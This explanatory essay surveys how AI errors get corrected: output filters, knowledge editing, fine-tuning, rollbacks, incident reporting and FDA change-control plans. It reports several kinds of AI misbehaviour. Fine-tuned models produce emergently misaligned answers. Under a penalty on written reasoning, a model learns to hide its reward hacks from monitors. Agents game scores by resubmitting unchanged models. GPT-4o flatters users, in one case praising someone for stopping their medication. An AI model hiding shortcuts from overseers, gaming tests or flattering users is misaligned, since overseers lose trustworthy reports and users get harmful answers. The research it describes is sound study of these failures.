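A network with billions of weights can be adjusted in far more ways, and often some repair exists that fixes one output and leaves the others almost unchanged. But engineers have to know which outputs to protect, and they can only check the ones they think of.

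### Filtering the outputs

The least intrusive correction leaves the network unchanged and adds a program that blocks some of its outputs. In 2015 Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google stopped the service from using the label, and when *Wired* tested it in 2018, a search for "gorilla" found nothing, even in a collection that contained pictures of gorillas. The filter ruled out that insult completely, which retraining could not have done, but it did not make the network any better at telling pictures of people and gorillas apart.

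Most filters have to classify each output, so they make mistakes too. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of the harmful outputs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. A filter also can't catch an error that isn't recognisable from the output. It can detect instructions for making a weapon, but the words "no tumour found" look the same whether or not they are true.

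### Editing a stored fact

Language models contain false or outdated information, and researchers have developed ways to change one fact at a time by altering a small part of the network. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests such edits in four ways. Suppose someone edits a model because a company has a new director. The model should give the new name when asked, and when the question is reworded. Its answers about unrelated matters should stay the same. It should also draw conclusions from the new fact, such as which company that person now runs.

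In one experiment, the team edited facts in a model with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to reason. With ROME, a well-known editing method, the model gave the new answer 36 per cent of the time after a single edit, but only 1 per cent of the time after a long series. After 100 edits, the model's accuracy on reasoning tests was close to zero. A newer method, AlphaEdit, was much more stable, scoring 43 per cent for single edits and 46 per cent for the series, and did little damage to reasoning. But the model drew the right conclusions from its new facts less than 9 per cent of the time.

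Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. A layer of a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and over many inputs these lists vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If σₖ measures the variation in direction k over n inputs, the typical size of the signal in that direction is σₖ/√n. An edit that shifts the list by cₖ in direction k therefore causes a relative change of

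Rₖ = √n|cₖ|/σₖ.

In one layer of a Llama model, the largest σ was more than 100 million times the smallest. A shift too small to matter in the direction with the largest σ could completely swamp the signal in the direction with the smallest, and later layers would work from the distorted result. Repeated edits can add up, and they also change the directions.

Ren and colleagues call their account a falsifiable hypothesis. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a competing explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They attribute the harm to damage to the strongest directions in the weights, which they find a model's general abilities depend on. The two teams measured different things, so both could be right, but engineers don't yet have an agreed explanation of why edits do harm.

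They also have reason to be careful about claims that a new method has solved the problem. In January, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced a method called MOSE and reported that it preserved general abilities where older methods damaged them. In September, *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on a different model, using facts written as free text, and the model's accuracy on three language tasks fell almost to zero by 500 edits. With ManiEdit's own method, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the unedited model's. The fix from Zhang's team, which protects the strongest directions, has reportedly worked for up to 20,000 edits. Both results are promising, but MOSE's case shows why independent tests matter.

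Models that write software show the same weakness. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), researchers made successive edits to teach such models about changes in programming tools. Four of the methods scored zero in most settings, and one edited model could only repeat "defdefdef". *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) found that existing methods did much better making many edits at once than one after another. A developer could therefore save up corrections and make them together, but users would encounter the known errors in the meantime.

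In Ren's experiments, the best results came from leaving the model's weights unchanged. A simple program stored the corrections as text, found the relevant one for each question and gave it to the model along with the question. The reasoning model then gave the new answer 85 per cent of the time for single corrections and 90 per cent for the series. This makes answers slower, but anyone can read the corrections and remove one that turns out to be wrong. It only helps with errors that someone can put into words, and a classifier's trouble with tumours near the collarbone probably isn't one of them.

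### Retraining on corrected examples

For that problem, the hospital would more likely collect scans of such tumours, label them correctly and train the network further, which engineers call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change every weight, and nothing in the procedure protects what the network could already do unless the training data includes some of the old examples.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas the training examples don't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of giving users code with security flaws without warning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were what researchers call misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where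 the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the flaws.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then tried steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's internal signals while it runs. Steering towards honesty roughly halved the rate, to between 20 and 25 per cent. Engineers can switch steering off again because it doesn't change the weights.

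Studies disagree about how easily the effect arises. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have found it in several model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning could change the weights only in a very restricted way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it more brittle, because small details of the training data made a big difference. A difference in response length explained most of that study's initial result, in which a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and correct them.

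The evidence on repairing misalignment is more encouraging than the evidence on preventing it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a second round of fine-tuning on good examples left little misalignment in most cases, whatever had caused it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal signals before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If this holds up, engineers could use these signals to decide which behaviour to recheck after a correction.

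### A correction that hid the error

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning.

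This is risky because training rewards the model for leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning. Suppose a shortcut raises the model's score by g, and mentioning it in the reasoning lowers the score by c. The net gain falls to g − c when the shortcut is mentioned, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts over both mentioned ones and honest work.

The results fit this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

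If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the correction by counting suspicious words would have thought it had removed most of the problem.

This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Another common training method may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. Under this penalty, models learned to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without it, the models were more misaligned on other tasks. Engineers who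 want to avoid both problems would need a further remedy.

### Ten failures in small models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had much more success. They assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and received the resulting model's scores on three to five tests.

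The scoring discouraged narrow repairs. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed, then took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40 per cent. They also hid one test from the agents. For all ten failures, the leading method improved the score on that test as well, and the gains carried over to larger models. When agents worked towards a single test instead of several, the result did not generalise.

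The agents' best methods also beat those proposed by 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. This comparison favours the agents, since each person had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

The repairs probably made the models worse at following instructions. To check for side effects, the team tested each model on college-level knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. That test had only 200 questions, so each drop could be due to chance, and the methods passed. But if the repairs had no effect on this ability, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times.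 The ten cases aren't fully independent, because several used the same model and all used the same questions, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss as chance.

The agents sometimes cheated too. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods were among those the team reported.

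In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. The agent had to correct all ten failures together, because correcting one can make another worse. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

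These corrections all required a test for each failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where the work is hard to check, AI agents could produce a convincing solution with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then be confident in a correction that had failed. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

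### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI had no suitable test for sycophancy when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. In one widely shared exchange, it praised someone for stopping their medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

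On 2 May, OpenAI published an explanation. The update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

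Engineers can go back to an earlier version without knowing which change caused the fault, which makes going back a good answer to Pearl's worry. It is also safer than a new repair, because it restores weights that people have already used, and the record of that use applies again. But engineers lose whatever the update improved, and going back can't remove an error that the earlier version also makes.

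Correction also depends on someone recognising the error, and in this case many users had liked it. The thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery because people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. A developer that relied only on its users' approval could have recorded the update as a success.

### Reports and recalls

Developers have reasons to overlook their own mistakes, so governments require some of them to report failures. An American manufacturer of medical devices generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the FDA publishes such reports in a database. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But if a system misses a tumour and the patient's doctors think the disease developed later, nobody will report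 the error.

Reporting also depends on honesty. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. The next month Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change what they do after a crash. Engineers could find the misclassification because the car kept detailed logs and its software had a separate component for classifying collisions. But Cruise had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and later admitted the report was false.

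Physicists who report an anomaly in good faith may also fear for their posts, as the leaders of OPERA found. American aviation has a partial remedy for this kind of fear. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

A recall can require a company to correct an error, but it doesn't ensure that the correction works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because some had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted around 20 cases since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had said an update would fix the problem. The district had cameras on its buses, so it could check the repair without relying on the company, much as physicists at Gran Sasso could use muons as an independent check.

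Outsiders have begun to investigate AI agents in a similar way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites two published investigations of incidents from 2026. The research organisation METR investigated one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and AISI investigated one that occurred during its own testing. Such investigations let other developers look for the same fault in their own systems, much as physicists who have read about OPERA will check their connectors.

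### Permission to change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement protects patients from careless updates, but it can delay the correction of a known error. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

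For AI software, the FDA expects the plan to have three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the system, test it and release the update, including the scores a new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a plan might let the maker of a tumour detector retrain it on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a separate test set. The maker could then release that version without applying to the FDA again, but it could not use the same plan to start selling the system for children.

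The plan makes it harder to explain away a bad result, because the manufacturer has to choose its tests and pass marks before it sees how the new version performs. Scientists do something similar when they register an analysis before collecting data. But a new version can pass even if it is slightly less accurate than the old one. If a detector finds 95 per cent of 300 tumours, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the detector may be slightly worse than the version it replaces. The tests will also miss any side effect that nobody thought to measure.

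These rules make a company answerable for its corrections, and recalls and investigations can involve outsiders. But the rules do much less to let outsiders examine the cause of an error. OPERA's physicists confirmed their diagnosis by reconnecting the cable and seeing the delay return to its old value. Google's comparison run was a similar test of the penalty on written reasoning. OpenAI published no such experiment for its thumbs-up reward, and nobody outside the company could run one without the model's weights and training data.
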